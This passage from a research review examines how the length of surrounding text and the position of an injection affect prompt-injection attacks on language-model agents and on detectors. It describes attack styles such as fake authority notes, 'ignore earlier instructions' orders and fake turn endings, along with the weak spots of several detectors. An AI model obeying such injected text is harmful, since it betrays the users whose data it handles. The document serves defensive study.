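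This result may matter more for manipulation than a modest loss of accuracy. An agent that reasons in writing often first expresses suspicion in that reasoning, so a shorter chain of reasoning gives it fewer chances to note that a message is odd, but also fewer chances to talk itself into obeying the message. *Reasoning Shift* studied maths problems, so it doesn't show which effect would matter more.

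### Searching and noticing

Suppose the user asks the email assistant whether any message tells AI systems to forward the lease. This is a cued search, because the request describes what to find. The request also shares words with message 41, and a current model would probably find the line among sixty messages. Now suppose the user asks only for a summary. Nothing in this request resembles the injection, so the assistant has to notice the line while summarising and then recognise that it is suspicious. Almost none of the tests above measure this uncued noticing.

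A high retrieval score does not prove that a model is good at noticing manipulation, partly because a cue telling the model what to look for helps so much. In *Lost in the Middle*, stating the wanted code in advance was enough to make lookup nearly perfect. Some remedies for long inputs also depend on a cue. Du and colleagues improved a small model's maths by having it recite the relevant information and then solve the problem from that short extract. At about 26,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. But an assistant that extracts only what is relevant to a summary of the office move might leave out message 41, which would stop the attack without anyone noticing it, or it might copy the injected request into its notes as another task.

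An assistant can also find a line without understanding what it means. The request to forward the lease is suspicious because it comes from an outside address and the user never asked for it. To see this, the assistant has to connect the line with the sender's details and a user request that may be many thousands of tokens away. In the experiments by Levy and colleagues, most models were more accurate when the two facts they needed were next to each other. Du and colleagues showed that a small model can repeat every word of a problem and still fail to use it.

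Retrieval tests rarely measure false alarms either, since nearly every text contains what the model is asked to find. A model could do well by always returning the closest match. If it looked for injections the same way, it would also report one in an inbox that had none.

A low score on *NoLiMa* doesn't prove that a model is bad at noticing manipulation. The test is difficult because the model must connect a museum with a city before it can tell that the hidden fact matters. Message 41 is easier to spot because it addresses AI assistants and tells them to keep something out of the summary, which is unusual in any email. It is also a command, and Hung and colleagues found that injected commands can draw attention away from the user's instruction. A model that would miss a fact about Yuki might therefore still react to message 41, although it could react by obeying it. An attacker can also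 disguise the message as an ordinary request from a colleague.

Developers can warn the agent in its system prompt to watch for instructions in emails and web pages. This gives the agent a general category to search for, but the warning seldom shares words with a particular injection. *NoLiMa* may therefore be a better guide to how well the warning works in long texts than tests in which the question and the relevant text share words. This is only an analogy, because *NoLiMa* contains no instructions to resist.

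Tests of anomaly detection usually include a cue as well. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, which measures whether models can recognise that text is missing. Performance on this test also declines with length, and the models are told to look for an omission.

Chroma's copying task comes closer to testing whether a model notices an anomaly without being told to look for one, although that was not its purpose. The experimenters gave models up to 10,000 repetitions of a word, such as "apple", with a single variation, such as "apples", and told them to reproduce the text exactly. Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the odd word without being asked. In one reply, it gave the word's approximate location and offered to either copy the text unchanged or correct it. In another, it described a stray "sf" among repetitions of "San Francisco" as an error and declined to make an exact copy.

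These remarks typically began at about 2,500 words, so greater length did not prevent them. Opus 4 may also have noticed the odd word in shorter texts but copied it without comment, as instructed. Chroma reports that the model refused 2.89% of attempts, but not how often it commented on the odd word at each length, so there are no alert rates to compare across lengths. Copying also forces a model to deal with every word in turn, unlike summarising, and a lone "apples" among thousands of identical words is far more conspicuous than one more request in a thread full of requests.

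## Experiments that vary the length of text around a fixed injection

Two experiments come close to keeping an injection fixed while changing only the harmless text around it. In both, undefended models obeyed injections about as often in long texts as in short ones, but some defences that worked on short texts failed badly on long ones. The experiments measured how often models obeyed injections, not whether they noticed them.

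### One paper at three lengths

LongPIBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers four common uses of language models: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a change to a program, and summarising an email thread. GPT-5 wrote 100 artificial cases for each task, one section at a time to keep long documents coherent. An attack succeeds if the model rates the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, calls the candidate qualified, approves the code, or puts the attacker's link in the email summary.

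The default attack imitates someone with authority. In the paper review task, a note in the name of the conference chairs demands a rating of 8 or 9 and warns that any other review will be invalid. Llama 3.1 8B, with no defence, gave all 100 papers the demanded rating. Without the note, it rated only 3% of them that highly.

For the length test, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the system prompt, the attack and the model fixed. The model received either the abstract alone, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. They changed the request only to ask for a judgement of the supplied parts. The added text came from the same paper, so it was much closer than random filler to what a real reviewer would read. The table shows attack success rates.

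| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Warning in the prompt | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Separators around the paper | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Request repeated after the paper | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% |

Only two defences, MetaSecAlign 8B and PromptLocate, worked on the abstract, and both did much worse on the full paper. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training to resist injections. PromptLocate first uses a detector to decide whether the text contains an injection. If it does, PromptLocate finds and deletes the injected passage, and the model reads what remains.

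The last column is a problem, though, because all seven of its figures equal the averages over four tasks that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere, while the length test covers only paper review. In their separate defence results for full papers alone, attack success is 100% against MetaSecAlign and 56% against PromptLocate. Attack success still rises with length, and by more than the table shows, but the comparison is less clean than Liu and colleagues describe. The first two columns differ by only a few points, which could be chance in a sample of 100.

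Other figures are inconsistent too. In one set of results, the same attack succeeded against the undefended Llama model 70% of the time on emails and 87% on code, but in another it succeeded 97% and 94% of the time. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size. The effect also holds on real documents. With papers that a 2024 machine learning conference rejected, attacks succeeded 99% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 87% against PromptLocate.

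PromptLocate's results are the most relevant to noticing manipulation, because it has to find the injection. On full papers, its first stage flagged every text, clean or injected, so the attacks that succeeded must have got past the second stage. PromptLocate either failed to find the injected passage or failed to remove enough of it.

MetaSecAlign's failure is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or that the injection's position relative to the trusted request may matter, but they did not examine the model's internals. The attack success rate also varied by task: it was 100% on papers and résumés, 71% on code and 40% on emails. Liu and colleagues caution that the larger 70B version may do better.

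The undefended model already followed the injected command 92% of the time with the abstract alone, so longer text could hardly have raised that rate, though it could have lowered it substantially. Adding thousands of words of harmless text did not lower attack success, which suggests that the extra text did not weaken the injected command much more than it weakened the user's request.

Length also does not explain every failure in the table. SecInfer, which uses extra computation when the model answers, kept attack success at 1% or less on three older benchmarks with short inputs, but it failed 92% of the time on a bare abstract, which is also short. The attack or the task probably made the difference. A reviewer has to rate the paper anyway, so the injection only has to change a number.

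### The same question in short and long passages

The paired experiment in *MINE* has more data and a cleaner comparison. Its 694 questions come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the extra text for the long versions, which had to stay on the original paragraph's topic without giving away the answer. The long versions averaged 4,927 tokens, while short passages of this kind usually have 100 to 300 words.

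The Qualcomm researchers used five styles of ordinary attack: a bare instruction, an instruction set off by special characters, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake end to the assistant's turn, and a made-up conversation that gradually changes the subject. An attack succeeded if the model produced the output specified in the injection. The table gives the average success rate over the five styles, first for short passages and then for long ones.

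| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Warning not to follow instructions in the data | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Warning about malicious content | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Markers on the retrieved text | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
| Question repeated after the text | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

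Without a defence, average attack success rates hardly changed. For Llama 3.1 70B, this is partly because two of the five attack styles already succeeded more than 96% of the time on short passages, so their rates had little room to rise. The average for the other three rose from 52.6% to 60.6% on long passages, mostly because the attack with special characters rose from 43.4% to 58.4%. In Qwen3, the same three styles succeeded slightly less often on long passages, so length has no consistent effect on undefended models.

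Long passages made some models worse at the user's task. With an injection present, Llama 3.2 3B answered 23.1% of the questions correctly on short passages and 9.3% on long ones, but it obeyed the injection equally often in both. The longer text may have weakened the influence of the question but not of the injection, or it may have made the answer harder to find.

The two warnings given to Llama 3.1 70B almost completely stopped working on long passages. The clearest example is the attack that fakes the end of a turn, which succeeded about 97% of the time at both lengths when there was no warning. A warning not to follow instructions in the data cut this to 22.8% on short passages, but only to 89.2% on long ones. Averaged over all five attack styles, attacks on long passages succeeded more often with either warning than with none.

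*MINE* attributes the collapse to dilution of the warnings, which fits the theory that padding can weaken a developer's instructions. A similar explanation is that the warning not to follow instructions comes before the retrieved text, so a longer passage moves it further from where the model starts its answer. The defence that repeats the question after the retrieved text keeps the question close to the answer at any length. It held up on average, although the fake end-of-turn attack's success rate still rose from 16.0% to 32.9%.

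The collapse did not occur in the other two models, so it is not a general rule. In Qwen3, the warning about malicious content lowered attack success by about 12 percentage points on short passages and 14 on long ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, neither warning had much effect at either length, so the extra text could not have weakened them much. The collapse is strong evidence about one model from 2024, and it gives researchers a reason to test others.

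Warnings can also fail on short inputs. In a separate test with agents, *MINE* put injections into short tool outputs. Attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 96.5% of the time without a defence and 93% to 94% of the time with the same two warnings. A developer who saw such a warning fail in a long agent task could blame the length of the context, even though the warning would have failed in a short one too.

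Defences that remove text also gave mixed results. RAGDefender groups retrieved passages by similarity and discards those that look adversarial. With this defence, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 52.3% of the time on short passages and 81.0% on long ones. With a trained detector, no attacks succeeded at either length, and the filter that *MINE* proposes kept the average attack success rate below 2%.

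The padding in this experiment was encyclopaedic prose, which presumably contained few instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't test a long thread full of legitimate requests, where theory predicts the most interference.

### Where the injection sits

Moving an injection within a document can change the result more than lengthening the document does. Liu and colleagues placed injections near the front, in the middle or at the end of each LongPIBench case. These positions were the introduction, methods section and conclusion of a paper, or the first line, middle and last line of code.

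Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, ran a similar test on agents. They built 30 long tasks in which an agent had to consult several sources, such as files, web pages and messages, and they placed the same injected instruction at different positions within each source. They counted only trials in which the agent had read the injection. The first four rows below come from LongPIBench and the last three from Guo and colleagues.

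| Task and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review, Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary, Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Paper review, Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

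The rise in code review is far too large to be chance in a sample of 100, but the rise in email summaries could be. In LongPIBench, injections were least effective at the front of the text and about equally effective in the middle and at the end. Attention theory had suggested that the middle of a long text would be the least effective position. Some of the effect of position may come from the text around the injection, because the parts of a document differ in content. For example, an instruction to approve a change could look odder on the first line of a program than further down.

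Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that injections near the end of a tool's output succeeded up to 70% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% for the main attack overall. They did not move the same injection between positions, so differences between tasks may explain part of the gap. *ToolHazard* (2026) tested placement directly by putting injections in different fields of a tool's response, and attacks in later fields succeeded more often.

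The effect looks weaker in GPT-5.4. In coding tasks, its results are nearly identical for the three positions, and in office tasks almost every attack failed regardless of position. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on different tasks, so the table can't show whether the weaker effect comes from the newer model or from the tasks.

The kind of file had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4, which followed an injected instruction 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. One type of injection succeeded 86% of the time in a README and 19% in a code file. People write README files to tell readers what to do, so an extra instruction there looks normal. An experiment that pads a README with source code would therefore change the apparent purpose of the text as well as its length.

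The injection's position also affects how to interpret LongPIBench's length test. That test probably placed the injection at the end, since the success rates in the main experiments match those for injections there. If so, a longer paper put more text between the trusted request and the injection, while the injection stayed right before the model's answer, which favours the attacker. Padding after the injection might have produced a smaller rise in attack success or even a fall, but none of these experiments varied length and position together.

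An injection's position within a whole task is separate from its position within one tool output. *ToolHazard* found that injections succeeded more often when the agent met them at an earlier step. Guo and colleagues tested all 24 possible orders in which agents could read their sources, in 1,440 tests, and found little difference. The way a study counts failures may explain some of this disagreement. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varies which tool output contains the injection and divides successful attacks by all trials, so an agent that finishes before it opens the poisoned output counts as having resisted the attack.

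### Evidence that longer text makes attacks fail

Some results suggest that extra text can protect a model, as theory predicts if padding weakens the injected command. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested complete, explicit injections on four recent models with no filler and with 8,000 tokens of it. Average attack success fell from 29.3% to 25.3%. The average conceals differences between the models, each of which faced 81 tests per condition:

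| Model | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 9.9% | 18.5% |

Only the drop for GPT-5.1 is clearly larger than the sampling error, and attacks on Qwen3.6 became more successful. Lee and colleagues also searched for the best wording separately in each condition, so the comparison measures what a persistent attacker could achieve at each length, rather than how the success of one fixed injection changes as the text around it grows.

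Guo and colleagues found that attacks in their coding tasks succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. They compared existing files, which differ in purpose and content as well as length. Shorter tasks were also easier to attack than longer ones, but longer tasks involve more steps and more legitimate work as well as more text.

An older result points in the same direction. In *AgentDojo*, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacker controls a large fraction of the tool output in those tasks. If so, adding harmless text to that output should weaken the attack. However, they did not test this, and the Slack tasks also differed from the other tasks in their tools and malicious goals.

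These results only weakly support the idea that harmless text protects an agent. Most of the changes are small, and their direction varies between models. In *MINE*, when the retrieved text was marked as a defence, longer passages lowered attack success for the two smaller models but made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 70B.

Claims that longer prompts resist attacks can also conflate added trusted text with added retrieved text. In *MINE*, repeating the user's question after a short passage added a few trusted words that reminded the model again what the user wanted, and attack success against Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70.5% to 29.4%. Adding thousands of words of retrieved text instead raised it from 70.5% to 75.5%.

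Trusted text doesn't always help either. On short passages, attacks on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded slightly more often when the prompt warned against following instructions in the data. The content and position of trusted text seem to matter more than its amount. A developer could therefore see fewer successful attacks after writing a long system prompt and still not know how a long inbox affects the success rate.

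### A student thesis on detection

*LLM based prompt injection detection accuracy* (Prudnikovas, 2025), a master's thesis from the National College of Ireland, measured how accurately models detect injections, not how often attacks succeed. Prudnikovas gave each model a text and told it to print the word "SUSPICIOUS" if the text contained an injection. The abstract refers to the effect of prompt size on the accuracy of "prompt injection attacks", which could be misread as a finding that long prompts defeat injections.

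Prudnikovas tested 1,001 injections, first on their own and then in the middle of the code of four news pages of different lengths. The table shows the share of correct answers with the simpler of two detection prompts. Prudnikovas did not test Mistral Large at the greatest length because of the cost.

| Added tokens | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.1% | 41.0% | 31.1% |
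| 838 | 96.9% | 81.2% | 74.8% |
| 4,826 | 91.1% | 44.3% | 36.2% |
| 10,455 | 97.3% | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| 50,263 | 96.3% | – | 13.6% |

All three models became more accurate at 838 tokens, less accurate at 4,826 and more accurate again at 10,455, although Prudnikovas had expected accuracy to fall steadily as the text grew. Each length used a different article, and the one with 4,826 tokens was about the dangers that Sherpas face on Everest. Since accuracy rose and fell at the same lengths for all three models, differences between the articles probably caused much of the variation.

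The improvement from no added text to 838 tokens is easier to explain. Some of the injections are short phrases such as "Allow access", which hardly look like an attack on their own but are clearly out of place in the middle of a news story about pharmacies. Prudnikovas suggests that training on large amounts of web data helps models spot such text inside a web page. A moderate amount of unrelated host text may therefore make an injection easier to notice, at least for a model told to look for one.

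With 50,000 added tokens, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 96.3% of the time and Ministral 3B 13.6%. The second detection prompt repeated the question after the text. This usually helped, but Ministral 3B did worse with it at the two longest lengths, scoring 4.5% at 50,000 tokens. Repeating an instruction after the data therefore doesn't reliably help small models.

The thesis included only three harmless inputs, which seriously weakens it as a test of noticing. A model that printed "SUSPICIOUS" every time would have scored 99.7%. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1 was very good at recognising injections in long pages (high sensitivity) or was ready to flag almost any page (a lenient criterion).

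### Newer models and longer inputs

Most of the evidence from controlled length tests comes from small or older models, but Liu and colleagues tried their authority attack on two newer ones. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5 9B. Without an injection, the models met the attacker's goal by chance in 8% and 10% of cases, respectively. Attacks in long documents can therefore still succeed against recent models, but these tests used only full documents, so they don't show whether length helped the attacker.

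For recent models, the remaining evidence is the comparison by Lee and colleagues and the file lengths in the study by Guo and colleagues. Neither found that longer text made undefended models clearly easier to hijack, but they did not test a defence like MetaSecAlign at several lengths on a recent flagship model, where the older results suggest length would be a problem.

The inputs were also short by current standards. The long passages in *MINE* had about 5,000 tokens, Lee and colleagues added 8,000, and a full scientific paper can exceed 10,000. An effect that is absent at 5,000 tokens could still appear at 500,000. A warning that failed at 5,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 70B may still work at that length in a stronger model.

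How often an agent notices injections can also change while the attack success rate stays the same. Guo and colleagues examined attacks that failed even though the agent had read the injection. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of these without comment and flagged or rejected 33.2%. GPT-4o flagged or rejected only 0.7%, ignored 81.3%, and tried but failed to carry out the remaining 18.0%. These percentages combine results from host texts of all lengths. If GPT-5.4 flagged injections in short files and silently ignored them in long ones, the attack success rate would be the same at both lengths, but users would not be told about the attacks in long files.

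## Tests of injection detectors on long inputs

Tests of detectors measure noticing more directly than attack success rates do, because a detector's only task is to label a text as injected or clean. Many detectors fail on long documents, either by missing the injection or by flagging clean text as well. But the better-controlled tests suggest that the kind of text around an injection often matters more than the amount. Some detectors do just as badly on a single email or a one-line tool output.

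### How detectors work

Small classifiers are the most common kind of detector. A developer trains one on texts labelled as injected or clean, and it learns to score new texts between 0 and 1. The software flags texts that score above a threshold, usually 0.5. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, by Zhuowen Liu (2026), who did not work on LongPIBench, compared fifteen of these classifiers. They have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so even the largest is much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. The maximum input they can read at a time ranges from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The most common limit is 512, a little under 400 words.

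When a text exceeds a classifier's input window, the software either cuts off the rest or scores the text in segments and keeps the highest score. If it cuts the text, the classifier never processes an injection beyond the cut. If it uses segments, harmless text can dilute an injection only within the same segment, however long the document is. But each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of clean segments would flag about 12% of clean 13-segment documents if its errors are independent.

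A known-answer test checks a text for injected instructions by testing whether the text changes a language model's behavior. The detector prompts the model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows. If the code is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the detector flags the text. DataSentinel is a version that uses a model trained against simulated attacks. A known-answer test could raise a false alarm on a long, clean text if the model lost track of the code.

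Attention Tracker and PIShield, both introduced in the theory section, read a language model's internal state. Attention Tracker measures attention to the user's instruction, and PIShield uses a trained classifier.

Finally, a developer can use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The prompt contains the text being checked, sometimes the user's request, and a question such as whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. Researchers often turn the answer into a score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". A judge can read far more text at once than a small classifier, but each check costs more.

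Many tests report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random injected text above a random clean one. As in the theory section's comparison of Attention Tracker and PIShield, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not depend on the detector's threshold, so it measures sensitivity rather than the criterion. Under the assumptions behind d′, an AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to one of about 1.9.

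### The same injection alone and inside a contract

A company that uses AI to review contracts has to feed it documents written by the other side, who may want to influence the result. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven small classifiers on detecting such attempts. All three researchers work at Ivo AI, which has its own contract review system. They used 683 commercial contracts from that system and 510 from a public collection. The median contract in each set had about 6,400 tokens, or 13 segments for most detectors.

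The injections were meant to change the answer to a specific question, such as whether the contract promises a certain level of service. Some were as blunt as textbook attacks, while others read like contract clauses. Heimann and colleagues scored each injection alone and then inside 60 contracts.

This design separates two reasons a detector may miss an injection. The detector may have no representation of the attack, meaning it learned nothing in training that would flag that kind of text, so it misses the injection even when the input contains nothing else. Or it may detect the injection on its own but miss it when other text surrounds it, which Heimann and colleagues call dilution.

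The table shows the results for four textbook-style injections. The last column includes only injections that the detector flagged when tested alone and contracts that it had already passed as clean.

| Detector | Injections flagged alone | Flagged inside a contract |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Wolf Defender | 3 of 4 | 67% |
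| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% |
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0 of 4 | – |

The table omits four detectors that flagged most of the 60 contracts even when they contained no injection. ProtectAI v1 lost almost all of its ability to detect these attacks when they were placed inside a contract, while Horizon Labs and the larger Prompt Guard 2 lost little. Dilution is therefore a serious problem for some detectors, but the 2% figure is the extreme case.

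Each detector missed most of the five injections written in the style of contract language even without the surrounding contract, so removing that text would not solve the main problem. Four of the seven detectors in the table flagged none of the five alone, and no detector flagged more than two. Heimann and colleagues also tested three statements that gave no instruction but claimed that lawyers had already settled the matter or that it was outside the review. Prompt Guard 1 flagged one of these alone, and the other six detectors flagged none.

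Horizon Labs did best among the small classifiers, partly because it reacted to any inserted text. It flagged 38% of contracts in which Heimann and colleagues had inserted something harmless, either a clause about sending notices or a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's date. That compares with 54% of contracts containing contract-style injections that it recognised when they were presented alone.

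These detectors read a contract one window at a time, and for most of them a window holds fewer than 400 words. The loss in detection occurs within a single window, so the study does not show that the detectors get worse as a contract gets longer. Embedding an injection in a contract also changes the kind of text the detector reads, not just the amount, so ProtectAI v1 might have failed because contract language makes a text look safe rather than because there was too much text.

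In a separate experiment, Heimann and colleagues varied the length of clean contract text directly. They took 300 starting points in the middle of contracts and scored the text that followed at 24 lengths, beginning with two tokens. Two detectors flagged nearly everything once a fragment reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical contract sentence. Prompt Guard 1's false alarm rate instead fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Most of the other detectors flagged almost nothing at any length.

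Language models did much better as judges. Heimann and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 text that was also split into 512-token segments. Opus 4.8 ranked every contract with an injection above the same contract without one, and it flagged none of the clean contracts. Haiku 4.5 ranked them nearly as well but flagged about 80% of contracts containing the harmless request to AI reviewers. Each segment therefore contained enough information to identify the attack, but the small classifiers failed to use it. Because the judges read short segments, their results don't show how well they would do with a whole contract at once.

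### Coherent text and neutral padding

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested the effect of the kind of surrounding text separately from the effect of its length. The injected instructions told a model to change its output, for example by translating it, and contained no harmful wording. Biswas surrounded each instruction with either a coherent, harmless document or neutral padding of the same length, and increased the length from zero to 600 characters (roughly 100 words).

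ProtectAI v2, the successor to the detector that did worst in the contract table, reacted in opposite ways to coherent documents and neutral padding. At 600 characters, it gave the injected instructions an average score of 0.007 in a coherent document and 0.600 in neutral padding. Without surrounding text, the score was the same in both conditions. Length alone cannot explain the difference, because it was equal in both conditions. The text also fit easily in the detector's 512-token window, so the software did not cut off the injection.

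This detector became more suspicious when inputs were lengthened with padding, but less suspicious when they were lengthened with coherent documents. Tests that use random or meaningless filler may therefore be poor predictors of how a detector handles a real inbox.

This result comes from only one of the experiment's two detectors, ProtectAI v2. The other, Prompt Guard 2, scored these instructions near zero in every condition, so neither kind of text had a signal to suppress. In the contract study's terms, Prompt Guard 2 had no representation of these attacks, while ProtectAI v2 had one that coherent text suppressed.

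A high score in padding does not prove that ProtectAI v2 recognized the instruction. It may have been reacting partly to the strangeness of the text, since the comparison did not include padding without an instruction. In the main tests by Biswas, which used instructions inside emails and tables, its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.44, which is below chance and means that clean documents tended to score higher than injected ones.

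### Detectors tested at several lengths

The paired passages in *MINE* test a detector at two lengths. INDIRECT-PIA, the trained detector that stopped every attack in that experiment, finds injected instructions and removes them before the model answers the question. This sometimes made the model's answers much less accurate. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly with this defence.

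| Attack | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 89.5% | 87.0% |
| Special characters | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 74.6% | 84.2% |
| Fake end of turn | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| Made-up conversation | 4.0% | 20.0% |

When the attack was the made-up conversation, the filter probably removed the answer along with the attack. This happened in both short and long passages, and slightly less often in the long ones, so the extra text was not the cause. These figures measure how well the whole system worked, not how often the detector missed an injection. But they still show that a trained detector can protect a model at about 5,000 tokens as well as it does on a paragraph, at least against the kinds of attack tested.

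*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that combines the text of an email with the user's request and the agent's proposed action. The paper reports that padding attacks with random harmless emails did not reduce the share of them the detector caught. This is weak evidence that such a detector would work in an ordinary busy inbox, because random emails are less coherent than a real thread.

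*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language-model guards that look for harmful requests from users rather than for injections. The guards judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts, and in 72% of those changes the guard missed a request it had caught before.

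Most of this effect came from the first passage. Going from one passage to ten changed few additional verdicts in most models, so She and colleagues concluded that length is unlikely to be the main cause. Irrelevant passages did less harm than relevant ones in three models but more in the other two.

However, the number of misses can grow faster than the number of changed verdicts. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts were new errors, compared with 95% with ten passages. Its total number of changed verdicts also increased more than the other models' did. More text therefore made at least one guard less accurate, although a single passage was enough to change verdicts in all five.

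### LongPIBench's detectors

LongPIBench tested nine detectors on its four long-document tasks, using the attack that imitates someone with authority. The table gives the false positive rate, followed by the false negative rate, for two of the tasks.

| Detector | Kind | Paper review | Email summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | Known-answer test | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test | 100% / 0% | 77% / 14% |
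| DistilBERT | Small classifier | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Small classifier | 75% / 0% | 95% / 0% |
| DeBERTa | Small classifier | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | Classifier on text embeddings | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Small classifier | 4% / 62% | 1% / 98% |
| PIShield | Internal state | 0% / 34% | 0% / 85% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention | 43% / 3% | 43% / 21% |

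Most of the detectors are close to useless on long inputs. A detector that flags every paper misses no injections, but it provides no more information than one that passes every paper. PIShield, DeBERTa and the embedding-based detector raised no false alarms on any of the four tasks. Of the three, only PIShield caught any injections, and its miss rate ranged from 13% in code to 85% in emails. On real documents, it again raised no false alarms and missed between 18% and 74% of injections.

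These results do not show that length caused the failures, because the experiment did not test the detectors on matched short texts. A detector that flags every full paper might also flag every abstract. Liu and colleagues did compare abstracts with full papers, but only for defences meant to stop a model from obeying injections.

At least one detector, the DistilBERT model in LongPIBench, was probably already failing on text that fits within its window. It appears to be one of two older classifiers that Liu excluded in *Passing the Test You Trained On* because they flagged every harmless chunk of README text, even though the chunks were only 80 to 220 words long.

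The other extreme results have several possible explanations. A known-answer test would flag everything if its model lost track of the secret code in long documents, or if the model couldn't reliably follow the instruction even in short texts. A classifier that reads only the beginning of each document would miss every injection near the end, as DeBERTa did, even if it could recognise the injections it did read. Testing the detectors on short versions of the same documents and checking which tokens reached each detector would help separate these explanations.

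LongPIBench's results for Prompt Guard 2 also conflict with those from other tests. The detector flagged between 41% and 95% of clean documents in LongPIBench's artificial cases. In the contract study, its two versions flagged at most 1% of clean contracts, although the contracts had thousands of tokens and one flagged segment was enough to count as a false alarm. In Liu's tests, it also flagged less than 1% of harmless tool outputs. Long documents alone evidently don't make Prompt Guard 2 flag everything. The results may differ because the experimenters divided the text or ran the model differently, and because contracts differ from LongPIBench's documents.

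### Failures on short texts

Some injections are hard to detect because the text does not contain enough information to identify them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. The clause made a neutral request in one email and claimed authority for a request in the other, for example by stating that company policy already allowed the assistant to reply.

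Prompt Guard 1 had an AUROC of 0.43 in telling the versions of the emails apart, and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59. Both were near chance (0.5), even though each input was a single email, without thousands of tokens of harmless text to hide the difference.

The test is demanding, perhaps unfairly so. The claim of authority is a problem only if the user has not given the assistant that permission, and the detectors saw only the email. A person who had not seen the user's instructions might not be able to tell which emails were manipulative either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly argue that a defence has to judge whether a request is appropriate in its context instead of searching for text that looks like an instruction.

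Training a model to resist injections can make it less likely to report them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two models on 4,300 injections written by people, telling them to summarise emails and flag suspicious content. Neither model sent the email that the attacker wanted. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, but a version with extra training against injections flagged only 54.6%. If such a model raised few alerts in a long thread, the cause could be this training rather than the thread's length.

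A poorly chosen threshold can cause as many misses on short texts as dilution does on long ones. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5 7B as a judge on instructions inside emails and tables, none of which exceeded 206 tokens. The judge's AUROC was 0.91 on attacks that tried to change the model's output, but it missed 80.5% of them because Biswas had set the threshold using ordinary standalone prompts. It flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents, so a lower threshold could have caught many of the attacks it missed.

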